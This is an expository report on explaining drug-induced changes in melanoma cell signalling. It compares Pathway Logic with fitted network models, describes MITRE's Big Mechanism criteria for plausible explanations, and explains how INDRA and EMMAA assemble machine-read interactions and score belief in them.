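Talcott and Knapp could find a definite chemical identity for only 8 of the 12 drugs, and solid evidence of how the drug works for only 5 of those 8. They analysed these five at the higher dose and counted a change if a level rose by at least a factor of 1.2 or fell to 0.8 or less. Their model explained 42 of the 107 changes. Their list of results shows where it did well:

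| Drug (target) | Phosphorylation changes explained | Total protein changes explained |
|---|---|---|
| AktI12 (AKT) | 8 of 11 | 1 of 10 |
| PD0325901 (MEK) | 6 of 11 | 1 of 12 |
| PLX4720 (BRAF) | 6 of 7 | 1 of 8 |
| Temsirolimus (mTORC1) | 8 of 11 | 1 of 12 |
| ZSTK474 (PI3K) | 9 of 13 | 1 of 12 |
| All five | 37 of 53 | 5 of 54 |

The model explains about 70% of the phosphorylation changes and 9% of the changes in total protein. The five total-protein changes it explains all result from blocked degradation of IRS1 or of BIM, a protein that promotes cell death. Most changes in the amount of a protein come from changes in gene expression or from the cell cycle. For instance, if a drug stops cells at one stage of the cycle, the proteins typical of that stage accumulate even though the drug doesn't act on them specifically. SRI's curators had concentrated on signalling instead.

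The figure of 42 out of 107 also leaves out predicted changes that did not occur, such as the rise in GSK3 phosphorylation. It counts only the observed changes that the model explains, and a model with enough rules could explain nearly all of them and still be unreliable.

The data have weaknesses too, since they come from a single experiment and repeated measurements of the same sample varied more than measurements of samples from different dishes. Talcott and Knapp chose their cut-off partly because it gave about as many changes as they expected from what is known about the drugs' biology. This is practical, but it lets prior beliefs influence which results need explaining.

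Rules in Pathway Logic have no rates, so the model can't predict how far or how soon a level falls, or which of two opposing effects dominates. It also treats a drug as removing its target completely, although the higher dose was only twice the one that gave 40% inhibition. Korkut's network gives a number for every change and can easily represent partial doses. It also includes viability and the cell cycle, which the rules do not cover.

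### What the errors revealed

Wrong predictions are easier to trace in Pathway Logic than in Korkut's networks. When Korkut's networks predict a level badly, the error depends on thousands of link strengths that the algorithm fitted together, so it can't be traced to any one of them. In Pathway Logic, a wrong prediction can be followed back along a short path to particular rules, and from them to particular experiments. From the mismatch over 4EBP1, for example, SRI's curators had a specific question about one rule, though answering it still requires new evidence.

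Both models had trouble with the CDK4 inhibitor, the drug for which Korkut's predictions were weakest. Talcott and Knapp could not identify its chemical structure, so they asked which blocked states could account for the changes it caused. Blocking AKT's activity explained all the falls in phosphorylation that their model covered, but not a rise in BIM. Blocking AKT should also have lowered the phosphorylation of RPS6, S6K1 and TSC2, but none of them changed significantly. Toxicity may account for some of these mismatches, as Korkut and colleagues suggested for their own errors, but the unidentified drug could also have targets that neither model includes.

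Korkut's network was the more useful model for c-Myc, although it had the weaker claim to describe a mechanism. Inhibiting BRAF or MEK lowered c-Myc in these cells, and Talcott and Knapp list both decreases as unexplained. Korkut's network did not explain how c-Myc falls either, but it could use the measured relationship to suggest a treatment.

The two models also explain differently why AKT phosphorylation rises when mTOR is inhibited. Talcott and Knapp attribute the rise to the blocked branch, in which spare mTOR goes into mTORC2. Korkut's average network has a negative link from phosphorylated mTOR to phosphorylated AKT, which Korkut and colleagues take to represent a known feedback loop. In the usual account of that loop, mTORC1 activates S6K1, which marks IRS1 for destruction and so weakens the signal that IRS1 passes to PI3K and AKT. Inhibiting mTORC1 would therefore strengthen that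 signal. Talcott and Knapp's rules include the first half of the loop, and IRS1 did rise, but their model takes PI3K as given, so IRS1 has no effect on AKT in it.

The temsirolimus measurements fit both accounts, and both processes may operate at once. An S6K1 inhibitor that leaves the mTOR complexes intact could help distinguish them. It should raise AKT phosphorylation if the feedback loop matters in these cells, but not if temsirolimus raises it only by freeing mTOR, because the S6K1 inhibitor would not free any.

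## The Big Mechanism evaluation of explanations

Talcott and Knapp wrote their account of the melanoma data for Big Mechanism, a DARPA programme in which several teams explained the same results by different methods. MITRE, which runs research centres for the US government, judged all the explanations by one set of criteria, as described in its final report on the programme (MITRE, 2018). Its staff recorded whether each model predicted a result correctly and, separately, whether the chain of interactions behind the answer had support. Their records therefore show how often a correct prediction came with an unsupported explanation.

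### From reading papers to explaining cells

DARPA launched the Big Mechanism programme in February 2014. *Big Mechanism Seeks the “Whys” Hidden in Big Data* (DARPA, 2014) begins with John Snow, who mapped cholera deaths in London in 1854 and found many of them close to one water pump. The map showed an association, but a person had to realise that the pump was spreading the disease. Paul Cohen, the programme's manager, thought that scientists who study complicated systems face the same problem on a far larger scale. Their knowledge is scattered across papers and databases that sometimes contradict one another, and nobody can read them all.

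Cohen wanted computers to read papers and extract individual interactions, assemble the interactions into larger causal models, and use those models to explain what happens in cells. He argued that cancer was a sensible place to start because papers about it describe how one protein affects another, and such statements should be easier for a computer to pick out than the causes discussed in sociology or economics. The eventual aim was a public model that would incorporate every new paper and link each of its claims to the data for and against it. Pharmafile's *How ‘deep reading’ of the scientific literature will benefit pharma* (2015) gives the program's cost as $45 million and its length as four and a half years.

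Under the stated aims of DARPA's *Big Mechanism*, prediction remains important but "causal explanation is primary". Cohen still counted on predictions to check causal models, since researchers can compare a model's implications with data they already have.

### Checking the reading without an answer key

MITRE evaluated the three jobs in order, one per phase. In the reading phase, four teams ran their programs on 1,000 papers for a week. For each interaction, a program had to return two molecules, what one did to the other, and the passage where it found the interaction. MITRE's biologists checked the output for 8 to 13 papers per team. They counted an interaction as correct if the passage supported it, even if the program had matched the molecules to the wrong database entries. The share of correct interactions, or precision, ranged from 0.23 to 0.63.

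Valenzuela-Escárcega, Babur and colleagues (2018), in *Large-scale automated machine reading discovers new cancer-driving mechanisms*, give examples of errors made by Reach, a program they built and entered in the evaluation. One sentence reported that mutant forms of the protein IDH speed up cell division partly by repressing CDKN2A, but Reach extracted the reverse, that CDKN2A controls IDH. In another paper, the researchers wrote that they had investigated whether the protein CIC promotes a mutant form of p53, and Reach recorded that CIC activates p53.

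MITRE had hoped to score the programs against a gold standard, a list of correct interactions that experts would extract from the same papers. Eight scientists with little experience of such work tried to produce one from 37 papers. They usually understood the sentences, with an average precision of 0.85, but they interpreted the task differently and often linked proteins to the wrong database entries, including entries for frogs, gorillas and squirrels. Of 40 interactions that MITRE checked closely, only three were right in every main respect. A usable list would have taken a lot of training and time. It would also have gone out of date, because biologists keep discovering interactions and don't always agree about known ones.

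The evaluators asked the programs to "show their work" and judged each interaction a program reported against the evidence it supplied. For the assembly phase, three MITRE biologists compiled a small reference set, limited to the main findings of ten papers. The most precise program found 19 of the set's 29 direct interactions (phosphorylations, dephosphorylations and bindings). It found only 4 of the 21 indirect or composite ones, such as "A, when bound to B, phosphorylates C", and the other three programs found none.

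### Six criteria for a plausible explanation

For the explanation phase, MITRE could have compared the models' output with laboratory results automatically, as the DREAM contests do. Its staff concluded that such concordance "did not specifically assess the explanatory power of mechanistic models", which was what the programme was meant to develop. They asked each team to return three things instead:

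- whether its model could predict the result, either by simulation or by reasoning over the structure of the network;
- for each result it explained, the interactions that connect the drug to the measured protein;
- the provenance of every interaction in the model, including the text for those that came from machine reading.

Sayed, Telmer and colleagues (2017), in *Recipes for Translating Big Data Machine Reading to Executable Cellular Signaling Models*, describe how their group kept such records. Their models begin as a table with a row for each component and columns for its activators and inhibitors, the papers that mention each interaction, and the sentences that describe it. Keeping the sentences lets readers catch mistakes, including one in the article itself. A sentence states that the drug nilotinib removes phosphate from CrkL, a target of the kinase BCR-ABL1, but Sayed and colleagues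 translate it as CrkL inhibiting BCR-ABL1.

MITRE called an explanation plausible if it met all six criteria in the table below. The failures in the right-hand column are invented, except the misreading of the sentence about CIC, but most use proteins from the SkMel-133 melanoma cells. S6 is the ribosomal protein referred to as RPS6 in the previous section.

| Criterion | An explanation that would fail it |
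|---|---|
| The model's answer agrees with the experiment. | The model implies that temsirolimus lowers AKT phosphorylation, which in fact more than tripled at one site. |
| The path connects the drug to the measured protein without a gap. | The path runs from mTOR to S6K1 and then stops, although the measured protein is S6. |
| Every interaction makes biological sense. | One step has S6 phosphorylating AKT, but S6 is not a kinase. |
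| Every interaction has a source. If the source is machine reading, at least one of the sentences supports the interaction. | "CIC activates p53" rests on a sentence about an investigation into whether CIC does so. |
| The explanation fits the cell line. | The path runs through PTEN, which SkMel-133 cells lack. |
| All explanations for a cell line use the same network. | A team has S6K1 restrain AKT when it explains a rise in AKT phosphorylation, and deletes that link when it explains a fall. |

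Of the six requirements, only agreement with the experiment concerns concordance. The other five limit which mechanisms a team can offer. Together they come close to requiring what Craver calls a how-plausibly model, one that is consistent with what scientists know about the parts and their activities.

MITRE illustrates the test with an imaginary cell containing proteins A to E, which are connected differently from the proteins in this report's earlier examples. A drug inhibits A, and phosphorylation of both D and E falls. A system explains the two results with four interactions:

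| Interaction | Evidence | Used to explain the fall in E | Used to explain the fall in D |
|---|---|---|---|
| A phosphorylates B | database entry | yes | yes |
| B phosphorylates C | the sentence "B phosphorylates C" | yes | no |
| C phosphorylates E | database entry | yes | no |
| B phosphorylates D | the sentence "D phosphorylates B" | no | yes |

The network gets both results right, so a score for predictions would treat the two answers alike.

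The path to E runs through B and C and has support at every step. The path to D runs through B alone, and the sentence given as evidence for its last step describes the reverse, with D acting on B. If that sentence is right, the path does not explain why D lost phosphate when A was blocked. MITRE counts the explanation for E as plausible but not the one for D.

The verdict on D concerns only the evidence the system supplied. B may well phosphorylate D, and another paper may report it, but nobody could tell that from the submission. The illustration also shows that the standard for evidence depended on its source. Someone had to read the sentences behind machine-read interactions, but the two interactions from databases needed only to have a source, so a mistake by a database's curators could pass.

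### Twenty results and six submissions

MITRE drew its first set of results from Korkut's data on SkMel-133 cells. It kept experiments with a single drug and picked phosphorylated proteins whose level had risen or fallen by more than half. Of the 22 results that met these conditions, it removed two because the drugs also act on many proteins other than their intended targets. Removing them was sensible, because a path that starts from the wrong protein can't explain anything, but the same doubt applies to some of the remaining drugs. Talcott and Knapp's group at SRI International acknowledges in *Explaining responses to drugs using Pathway Logic* that it took the drugs' mechanisms from a small sample of the literature and that any of the drugs could have other effects.

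Together, the teams found plausible explanations for all 20 results. The best system explained 19 and the next best 17. Their paths contained zero to six interactions. Some had zero because the drug directly targeted the measured protein, as when an AKT inhibitor lowers the phosphorylation of AKT. The median was three interactions for the best system and two for the next best.

MITRE also published a matrix with a verdict for each of six submissions on each of the 20 results. Counting its cells gives the following totals:

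| Submission | Supported | Unsupported | Wrong prediction | Not attempted or out of scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 19 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 17 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 13 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| 1 | 11 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 11 | 5 | 0 | 4 |
| 3 | 4 | 9 | 0 | 7 |
| All | 75 | 25 | 2 | 18 |

Excluding the wrong predictions and the results that teams didn't attempt, 100 explanations remain, and 25 of them lacked support. If MITRE had scored only the predictions, those 25 would presumably have counted as successes, and the teams would have been right in 100 of 102 attempts. Submission 3 would have been right on all 13 results it attempted, although only four of its explanations had support. The matrix is therefore direct evidence that a system can make a correct prediction but give an unsupported explanation for it.

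The near-perfect record on predictions is less impressive than it looks, because the teams received the list of results before they explained them. A model's "prediction" was therefore a check that it agreed with a known answer. The direction of the change was also easy to guess, since a model that always predicted a fall would have been right for 16 of the 20 results.

The four rises were harder to explain than the falls. Submissions gave supported explanations in nine of the 24 cells for rises (38%) and 66 of the 96 cells for falls (69%), and both wrong predictions were about rises. A simple chain from a blocked kinase can explain a fall, but explaining a rise usually requires something like the feedback loop or the blocked branch described earlier. For each of the two rises in AKT phosphorylation under temsirolimus, only two of the six submissions gave a supported explanation.

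The 20 results are also far from independent. They come from six drugs, and eight are measurements of S6 at two nearby sites under four drugs. The best system used only 25 interactions in all its explanations, half of which had three or more steps, so the explanations must have shared many steps. An error in one shared step would have undermined several explanations.

MITRE asked teams only about proteins that had changed a lot. In the HPN-DREAM contest, a network lost marks for placing unaffected proteins downstream of the drug's target. MITRE's selection of results would not reveal a model with too many links, and neither would Talcott and Knapp's count of explained changes. The evaluators could have included some false results, such as a rise in a protein that had actually fallen. If a system also found plausible paths to those, its other explanations would deserve less confidence.

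Rival paths could also receive the same label. Different teams submitted similar plausible explanations for the fall in S6 phosphorylation under a PI3K inhibitor. But for the fall in phosphorylation of another protein, 4EBP1, under an inhibitor of the kinase SRC, three submissions had different supported explanations. The cell may use more than one of these paths, but the criteria gave no way to choose among them.

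### How unreliable reading produced supported paths

Machine reading supplied 10 of the 25 interactions (40%) in the best system's explanations and 18 of 29 (62%) in the next best system's. These shares are surprisingly high for such error-prone programs. The most precise program in the reading phase had a precision of 0.63. If errors were independent, a three-step path built by picking interactions at random from its output would have a 0.25 chance (0.63³) of being entirely correct. For the least precise program, the chance would be about 0.01.

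The teams avoided this by discarding most of the interactions their programs had extracted. They started with thousands to millions and typically kept about one in a thousand. Some kept only interactions connected to the measured proteins, or used rules such as "only kinases phosphorylate" to remove nonsensical ones.

Many teams also trusted an interaction more if several passages or sources reported it. Valenzuela-Escárcega and colleagues tested such a filter in their study of cancer genes. An outside cancer researcher judged 65% of the hypotheses that depended on Reach's output to be correct, and 80% when the hypotheses used only interactions that Reach had found at least twice. *Automated assembly of molecular mechanisms at scale from text mining* reports that agreement between reading programs was also a useful sign of reliability. Repetition is weaker evidence when several papers repeat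 a claim from the same experiment.

People also did much of the work. MITRE recorded their part in each submission, and if it numbered the submissions the same way in that record as in the matrix, the two best systems differed a good deal:

| Task | Submission 2 (19 explained) | Submission 6 (17 explained) |
|---|---|---|
| People curated interactions for the starting model | yes | no |
| The system used databases that people had curated | yes | yes |
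| People wrote biological rules for automatic filters | yes | yes |
| People measured the reading programs' error rates for use in filters | no | yes |
| People filtered individual machine-read interactions | yes | no |
| People picked out the explanatory paths | yes | no |

Submission 6 did well without anyone choosing its paths by hand, although people had prepared its databases and rules. Submission 3, with four supported explanations, was the only one that had neither a starting model curated by people nor a curated database. Six submissions are too few to do more than hint that curated knowledge mattered. MITRE adds that in the models that explained most of the results, more than half of the interactions came from human curation, either by the team or in public databases. It suggests that this dependence arose partly because programs could read only open-access papers, and that better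 reading programs might reduce it.

### Differences between cell lines

MITRE then set a harder task, using data from *Systematic analysis of BRAFV600E melanomas reveals a role for JNK/c-Jun pathway* (Fallahi-Sichani, Moerke and colleagues, 2015). Korkut's group had measured one cell line 24 hours after treatment. Fallahi-Sichani and colleagues treated ten BRAF-mutant melanoma lines with four RAF inhibitors and one MEK inhibitor at seven doses. They used antibodies to measure 17 signalling proteins and four markers of the cells' state at five time points between 1 and 48 hours.

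They fit a regression for each cell line that used the protein measurements to predict how many cells would survive. In cross-validation, the regressions accounted for about 84% of the variation on average. They did not present the regressions as a mechanism, and wrote that mechanistic models of these responses would require measuring more proteins and trying more perturbations. The teams in the evaluation had to propose mechanisms anyway, although they could use the literature as well as the data.

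MITRE chose five findings:

| Measured protein | What the teams had to explain |
|---|---|
| Phosphorylated S6 | It falls with dose in five cell lines, under all five drugs. |
| Phosphorylated ERK | One hour after low doses, it rises in the line LOXIMVI; in RVH421 it falls with dose at all times. |
| Phosphorylated histone H3, a mark of dividing cells | In LOXIMVI, the drug AZ628 lowers it and the other drugs do not. |
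| Phosphorylated AKT | At intermediate times, it falls in the line WM115 but not in C32. |
| Total c-Jun, a protein that switches genes on | It rises with dose in RVH421 and falls with dose in C32. |

Every team had to explain the S6 finding and at least one other. The other findings are contrasts between two cell lines or between drugs, so an unbroken path from drug to protein is not enough to explain them. If the same path exists in RVH421 and C32, for example, the team also has to say what differs between the two cell lines to explain why c-Jun rises in one and falls in the other.

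Two teams answered the c-Jun question differently. One proposed that the network is bistable, meaning it can settle in either of two stable states, so a modest difference between the cell lines could leave c-Jun high in one and low in the other. The other team used gene expression data to argue that the lines differ in two pathways that control c-Jun, one of which the drugs do not affect.

Experiments could help distinguish these ideas. In a bistable system, c-Jun's level can depend on the cells' history, so if researchers raised the dose and then lowered it, c-Jun might stay high at doses where it had at first been low. If a pathway that the drugs don't affect keeps c-Jun high, also blocking that pathway should lower c-Jun.

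There was no answer to compare the teams' proposals with. Fallahi-Sichani and colleagues found that in about half of the cell lines, c-Jun activity falls within hours of treatment and then rises over the next day or two, but they had not yet identified the processes responsible. Together, the teams produced explanations for all five findings, but MITRE did not publish a matrix of verdicts on them. In the three models that teams built from scratch for this task, 21% to 47% of the interactions came from machine reading alone.

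### Two kinases that act on S6

The S6 finding looks simpler than the others because all five lines respond alike, but it led to a disagreement that closely matches the drug example at the beginning of this report. The drugs lower ERK activity, and ERK is connected to S6 by two routes. In one, ERK activates the kinase p90 S6K (also called RSK), which phosphorylates S6. In the other, ERK signalling influences mTORC1, which activates p70 S6K (called S6K1 in the previous section), and p70 S6K also phosphorylates S6. In the letters of the earlier example, ERK is A, RSK and p70 S6K are B and C, and S6 is E.

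There is good evidence that both S6K1 and RSK can phosphorylate S6. According to *Ribosomal Protein S6*, the protein has five phosphorylation sites (235, 236, 240, 244 and 247), and S6K1 can phosphorylate all of them. *Erk in Kidney Diseases* reports that mice lacking both S6K1 and its close relative S6K2 still phosphorylate S6 at sites 235 and 236, and that later studies traced this to RSK. *Signaling Pathways Involved in the Regulation of mRNA Translation* explains that RSK shares many targets with the S6 kinases because it recognises similar sequences. The antibody used for the S6 finding detects phosphorylation at sites 235 and 236, which either kinase could have caused.

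Some teams found only one of the routes. Others found both and used gene expression or other information about the cell line to justify choosing one. Expression data can rule out a kinase that the cells don't make, but if the cells make both kinases, it can't show which one is responsible. The data set includes antibodies for the phosphorylated forms of both, but these can't show that either, for the same reason as in the earlier example.

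Inhibiting each kinase separately might not distinguish the routes, because the result from mice suggests that either kinase may be enough.

An explanation through either kinase could meet all six of MITRE's criteria. It would predict the fall, connect ERK to S6, have published support at every step and fit the cell line. A team could also use one network for every explanation and still have the wrong kinase. MITRE sees the disagreement as a strength because the systems identified competing hypotheses that a laboratory could test. This is fair, but it means that the test, though good at rejecting badly supported explanations, could not distinguish between two well-supported ones.

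### The gap between plausible and true

As in the drug example, a path can be wrong even when every step in it is right. A path had to fit the cell line, which ruled out any path through a gene the cells had lost, but nobody had to show that the steps occur together in melanoma cells or that the signal takes that path after treatment.

In the reading phase, MITRE accepted a passage only if it concerned the paper's own experimental results. The criteria for explanations required a sentence to support the interaction but did not require it to report a result, so a sentence from an introduction that repeats what other researchers believe could be enough. The rules in Pathway Logic have better provenance, because each can be traced to records of particular experiments.

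Experiments with a laboratory robot show that results can contradict published statements and can also support claims that the papers do not make. *Testing the reproducibility and robustness of the cancer biology literature by robot* describes how the robot, called Eve, tested claims that a program had extracted from papers on cancer. In two cases, it found a statistically significant effect that the original paper had reported as not significant. In two others, the program had misread the papers and extracted the claims that the drug silibinin lowers the expression of the genes PTEN and uPA. Human readers could not find these claims in the papers, but the robot found significant evidence for both. Some of the 25 unsupported explanations could likewise be true by luck, but this gives no reason to believe any particular one of them.

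The verdicts also depend on the judges. MITRE used its own biologists, three of whom co-wrote its report, and gives no figure for how often they agreed about plausibility. Some criteria leave little room for disagreement, such as whether a path has a gap, but it can be harder to decide whether an interaction makes biological sense or whether a sentence supports it. When the same three biologists compiled the reference set for the assembly phase, all three had independently found only 56% of the interactions they eventually agreed to include.

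The judges also worked closely with the teams, who took part in several trial runs and helped shape the tasks. The teams could therefore fix technical problems and learn what the evaluators would accept. This is useful for building systems, but it makes the scores less independent than those of a contest with hidden data.

MITRE did not test any of the explanations in the laboratory and recommended that others do so. Other groups had already run such experiments on some of these cells. Korkut and colleagues tested their prediction about c-Myc with a drug that lowers c-Myc. Fallahi-Sichani and colleagues suspected that c-Jun was protecting melanoma cells from RAF inhibitors, so they added an inhibitor of JNK, the kinase that activates c-Jun, and more cells died in four of the lines. Lowering c-Jun directly in two of these lines had a similar effect. The c-Jun experiments support a causal role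 for c-Jun in the cells' survival, but the teams' explanations of why c-Jun rose remain untested.

In interviews at the end of the programme, the teams told MITRE that the evaluation had led them to build tools for assembling interactions and generating explanations automatically. Some would have liked it to turn to explanation earlier. They also found the data limiting, because Korkut's data covered too few time points and the second set covered too few phosphorylated proteins. Several teams had planned to extract experimental methods and observations from papers, but gave this up because it did not affect their evaluation results. MITRE concluded that scientists want this information alongside a claim about a mechanism, and recommended more research on how to collect and present it.

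## Tracing interactions to their sources in INDRA and EMMAA

MITRE required the Big Mechanism teams to give a source for every interaction in an explanation. INDRA, which simulated the waves of p53 in an earlier example, came out of the same programme and records the sources of interactions from hundreds of thousands of papers. Its developers, including Benjamin Gyori and John Bachman, later built EMMAA, which uses INDRA's output to explain experimental results and updates its models daily. Anyone who doubts a step in an explanation can look up the sentences behind it. But a reading program may have misread those sentences, or ten of them may repeat a single finding, so a long list of sources is not always strong evidence.

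### Statements and their evidence

Biologists describe the same interaction in many ways. One paper may say that MEK1 phosphorylates ERK2, and another that MAPK1 is a substrate of MAP2K1. Both mean the same thing, because MAP2K1 and MAPK1 are the genes for MEK1 and ERK2. INDRA converts both sentences into the same standard record, called a statement. A statement has a type, such as phosphorylation, activation or binding, and lists the molecules by their identifiers in standard databases. It can also record details such as the phosphorylation site or a mutation in one of the proteins.

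INDRA uses separate reading programs such as Reach to process most of its sentences, and it converts database entries directly. Gyori, Bachman and colleagues (2017), in *From word models to executable models of signaling networks using automated assembly*, give the example "MEK1 phosphorylates ERK2 at threonine 185 and tyrosine 187", which INDRA turns into two statements, one for each site. They designed statements around the rule "don't know, don't write", so a statement contains only what its source reports. A simulation also needs details such as the number of reaction steps and their rates. INDRA adds these assumptions when it turns the statements into equations, which keeps the modeller's guesses separate from what the sources reported.

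Each statement also has a list of evidence. Each item on the list, called a mention, is either a database entry or a sentence from which one reading program extracted the interaction. INDRA stores the sentence and the paper's identifier with each mention, along with the cell line or disease if the source gives one.

### Merging and ordering the statements

Bachman, Gyori and Sorger (2023), in *Automated assembly of molecular mechanisms at scale from text mining and curated databases*, ran INDRA on the output of six reading programs. The programs had processed 567,507 articles about human genes, but only the abstracts for about two-thirds of them. That output and several databases produced about 6.7 million statements.

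Many of these statements were unusable. INDRA removed sentences that only state a hypothesis, such as those with the words "we tested whether". It then corrected the names of molecules. "ER", for example, can mean the endoplasmic reticulum, the oestrogen receptor or an emergency room. Reach picks the same meaning every time, while INDRA uses the surrounding text to choose. INDRA then discarded the 38% of statements that still contained a name with no identifier, often a vague word such as "signaling". It also corrected the numbering of phosphorylation sites, because many papers use mouse and human numbering interchangeably.

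About 2.9 million statements remained. INDRA merged statements that had the same type, the same molecules in the same states and the same site, and it combined their lists of evidence. This left about 900,000 different statements. Of these, 63% had a single mention, while 82 statements had more than 1,000 mentions each. The statement that the protein p53 binds MDM2 had 2,494.

Merging can also fill gaps in databases. One database recorded that the protein RCHY1 attaches a small tag called ubiquitin to the protein p73, and cited a paper but not the supporting passage. INDRA matched the entry with seven mentions from newer papers, so readers can see what other researchers wrote about the interaction. The seven mentions come from only four sentences in two papers, because several reading programs found the same sentences.

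Statements can also overlap without being identical. "MAP2K1 phosphorylates MAPK1 at threonine 185" is a more specific version of "MEK phosphorylates ERK", since MAP2K1 belongs to the MEK family and MAPK1 to the ERK family. INDRA treats one statement as a refinement of another if it is more specific in at least one respect and less specific in none. Evidence for a specific statement also counts for the general one, but not the reverse. For example, the literature has 2,268 mentions of the phosphorylation of CREB, a protein that switches on genes, but only three mentions of the kinase encoded by RPS6KA1 phosphorylating CREB1 in particular. The 2,268 general mentions don't show which kinase is responsible.

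This ordering also prevents double counting. Pathway Commons, which combines many databases, contains at least eight different descriptions of MAP2K1 phosphorylating MAPK1. A modeller who added all eight to a simulation could include the same reaction several times.

### The belief score

INDRA uses two error rates for each source to estimate how likely a statement is to be correct. The random error rate, *r*, is the chance that a reading program misreads any one sentence. The systematic error rate, *s*, is the chance that the statement is of a kind the program gets wrong however many sentences it reads. For example, Sparser, another reading program, wrongly extracted "MAOA binds MAOB" from ten papers. The papers reported a statistical association, which Sparser misread as physical binding between the two proteins.

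If a program finds *n* sentences for a statement, the statement is wrong either because of a systematic error or because the program misread all *n* sentences by chance:

belief = 1 − [*s* + (1 − *s*) × *r*ⁿ]

An older version of INDRA set Reach's default rates at *r* = 0.3 and *s* = 0.05. With these rates, the belief is 1 − (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.3), or 0.67, for one sentence and 1 − (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.027), or 0.92, for three. Sentences from Reach alone cannot raise the belief above 0.95.

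If several sources support a statement, INDRA multiplies the terms in square brackets. With three sentences from Reach and one from Sparser, which had the same default rates, the chance of error is 0.076 × 0.335, or about 0.025, so the belief rises to 0.97. By default, a single entry in BioGRID, a curated database of protein interactions, gives 0.98, more than any number of sentences from Reach alone could give.

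Sentences that deny an interaction lower the belief INDRA assigns to it. INDRA calculates a belief for the denials in the same way as for the supporting sentences, then multiplies the belief in the statement by the chance that the denials are wrong. If Reach finds three sentences for a statement and one against it, the belief falls from 0.92 to about 0.3. A denial of a specific statement does not lower the belief in the general one, which is sensible because failing to find phosphorylation at one site doesn't rule it out at another.

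### Checking the scores against the sentences

To measure how often the statements were correct, Bachman and Gyori read the sentences behind 1,800 of them. They counted a statement as correct if at least one sentence, read in the context of its paper, supported it. For Reach, the results differ considerably from the default scores:

| Sentences found by Reach | Belief with default rates | Correct when checked | Belief with *r* = 0.4 and *s* = 0.2 |
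|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 57 of 119 (48%) | 0.48 |
| 2 | 0.86 | 26 of 41 (63%) | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0.92 | 25 of 36 (69%) | 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.95 | 26 of 36 (72%) | 0.79 |
| 10 | 0.95 | 20 of 24 (83%) | 0.80 |

The default error rates were too low, but the form of the equation is about right, since much higher rates bring it close to the measurements. Bachman and colleagues estimated the rates from the checked statements and found that the formula fitted the data much better than one without a systematic error rate. A formula without that rate would predict that a statement supported by ten sentences is almost certainly correct.

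Agreement between reading programs was a better sign that a statement was correct than the number of sentences supporting it. If only Reach found a statement, a second sentence made it more likely to be correct, but further sentences added little. More sentences from Reach kept raising that likelihood only when another program had also found the statement. However, 81% of the statements in the collection came from a single program.

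The formula treats the errors of different programs as independent, which they are not. One paper reported that its authors' first attempts had not identified direct phosphorylation of the protein PPARγ by the kinase MST2. Three programs wrongly extracted the claim that MST2 phosphorylates PPARγ. If each program had Reach's default error rates, the formula would give that claim a belief of 0.96 from this sentence alone.

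Bachman and colleagues therefore also trained a machine-learning model on the checked statements. It uses the number of papers that support a statement, the length of the sentences and whether they contain the word "promoter", which often means that a protein binds to DNA rather than to another protein. They scored the models by the area under the precision–recall curve, on which random ranking would score about 0.73 and perfect ranking 1. The machine-learning model scored 0.89 with the numbers of mentions alone and 0.94 with all the information, including database entries. Among the models that used only the numbers of mentions, INDRA's formula scored highest.

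### New entries for databases and reasons for correlations

A curator who wants to extend a database can use the belief scores to decide which statements to check first. Bachman and colleagues compared their statements about protein binding with BioGRID. About 26,000 were already in BioGRID, and about 101,000 were not. They estimated from the scores that at least 28,600 of the missing statements were correct, which would add about 6% to BioGRID's 480,000 human interactions.

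These statements are only candidates for addition, and someone still has to read the source sentences. The best place to start is the roughly 2,200 missing statements with a belief above 0.9, of which about six in seven should be correct. The expected share drops to 67% for those between 0.8 and 0.9. This is lower than their belief scores because curators have already entered many of the correct statements with such scores, so a larger proportion of the remaining ones are errors. One candidate, the binding of the protein KIF1C to RAB6A, had 40 mentions and a belief of 0.82. The researchers looked up the papers and found that two kinds of experiment had demonstrated the interaction.

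They also used the statements to explain data from the Cancer Dependency Map (DepMap), which switches off genes in more than 700 cancer cell lines and measures how well the cells grow. If switching off two genes has similar or opposite effects across many lines, the genes may be related. For example, the effects of switching off CHEK2 and CDKN1A are correlated, possibly because CHEK2 activates CDKN1A.

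The full INDRA network offered an explanation for 22% of the strongest correlations, compared with 11% for a version without the interactions found only by machine reading. Of 345,077 significantly correlated gene pairs, only 21,475 (6.2%) had an explanation from INDRA, BioGRID or shared membership of a Reactome pathway. INDRA was the only source for 4,819 of them.

"Explanation" has a weaker meaning here than in the Big Mechanism evaluation. An explanation could be a direct link between the two genes, shared membership in a protein family or complex, or a link involving their families. The researchers did not accept longer chains because they could not be sure the steps were causally connected. The data also can't show which gene acts on the other, or whether both respond to a third, because a correlation has no direction.

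### How EMMAA tests a model

EMMAA stands for Ecosystem of Machine-maintained Models with Automated Analysis. Gyori's group developed it in a later DARPA programme, Automating Scientific Knowledge Extraction (ASKE). Each of its models covers a disease or a pathway. EMMAA collects new papers every day, updates the models with the statements INDRA extracts from them, and then repeats a set of tests.

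According to EMMAA's *Model Testing and Analysis*, each test starts from an observation that a perturbation changed something, possibly through many intermediate steps. The first set of observations came from a collection of findings that experts had recorded from papers. A test applies to a model only if the model includes both the perturbation and the thing measured. EMMAA then searches the model for a path from one to the other whose overall effect has the same sign as the observed change.

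For the observation that vemurafenib, a RAF inhibitor, reduces the phosphorylation of MAPK1, the path could be:

| Link | Effect | Sign |
|---|---|---|
| Vemurafenib to BRAF | inhibits | − |
| BRAF to MAP2K1 | activates | + |
| MAP2K1 to MAPK1 | phosphorylates | + |

Multiplying the signs gives minus, so the path predicts a fall in MAPK1 phosphorylation, and the test passes. EMMAA's documentation gives the sign here as positive, which must be a slip. The path is the explanation, and a user can open each link to read the sentences supporting it. If vemurafenib had been observed to increase MAPK1 phosphorylation, this path would not count, and EMMAA would need to find another with an even number of inhibitions.

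A test can therefore fail because of one missing protein. EMMAA's *ASKE Month 5 Milestone Report* describes a melanoma model that passed only 4% of its tests and lacked MAP2K1, which is immediately downstream of BRAF. Without MAP2K1, the path in the table is incomplete. The developers had chosen which proteins to include based on the type of cancer. When they built a model around the Ras pathway instead, the first version passed 34%.

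### Stricter and looser models

EMMAA can turn the same statements into several kinds of model. The least detailed is an unsigned graph, which records only that one molecule acts on another. A signed graph also records whether the effect is activation or inhibition. The most detailed is a set of reaction rules that specify the state of each molecule. A path through these rules can break if one rule produces MAP2K1 phosphorylated at one site and the next requires it to be phosphorylated at another.

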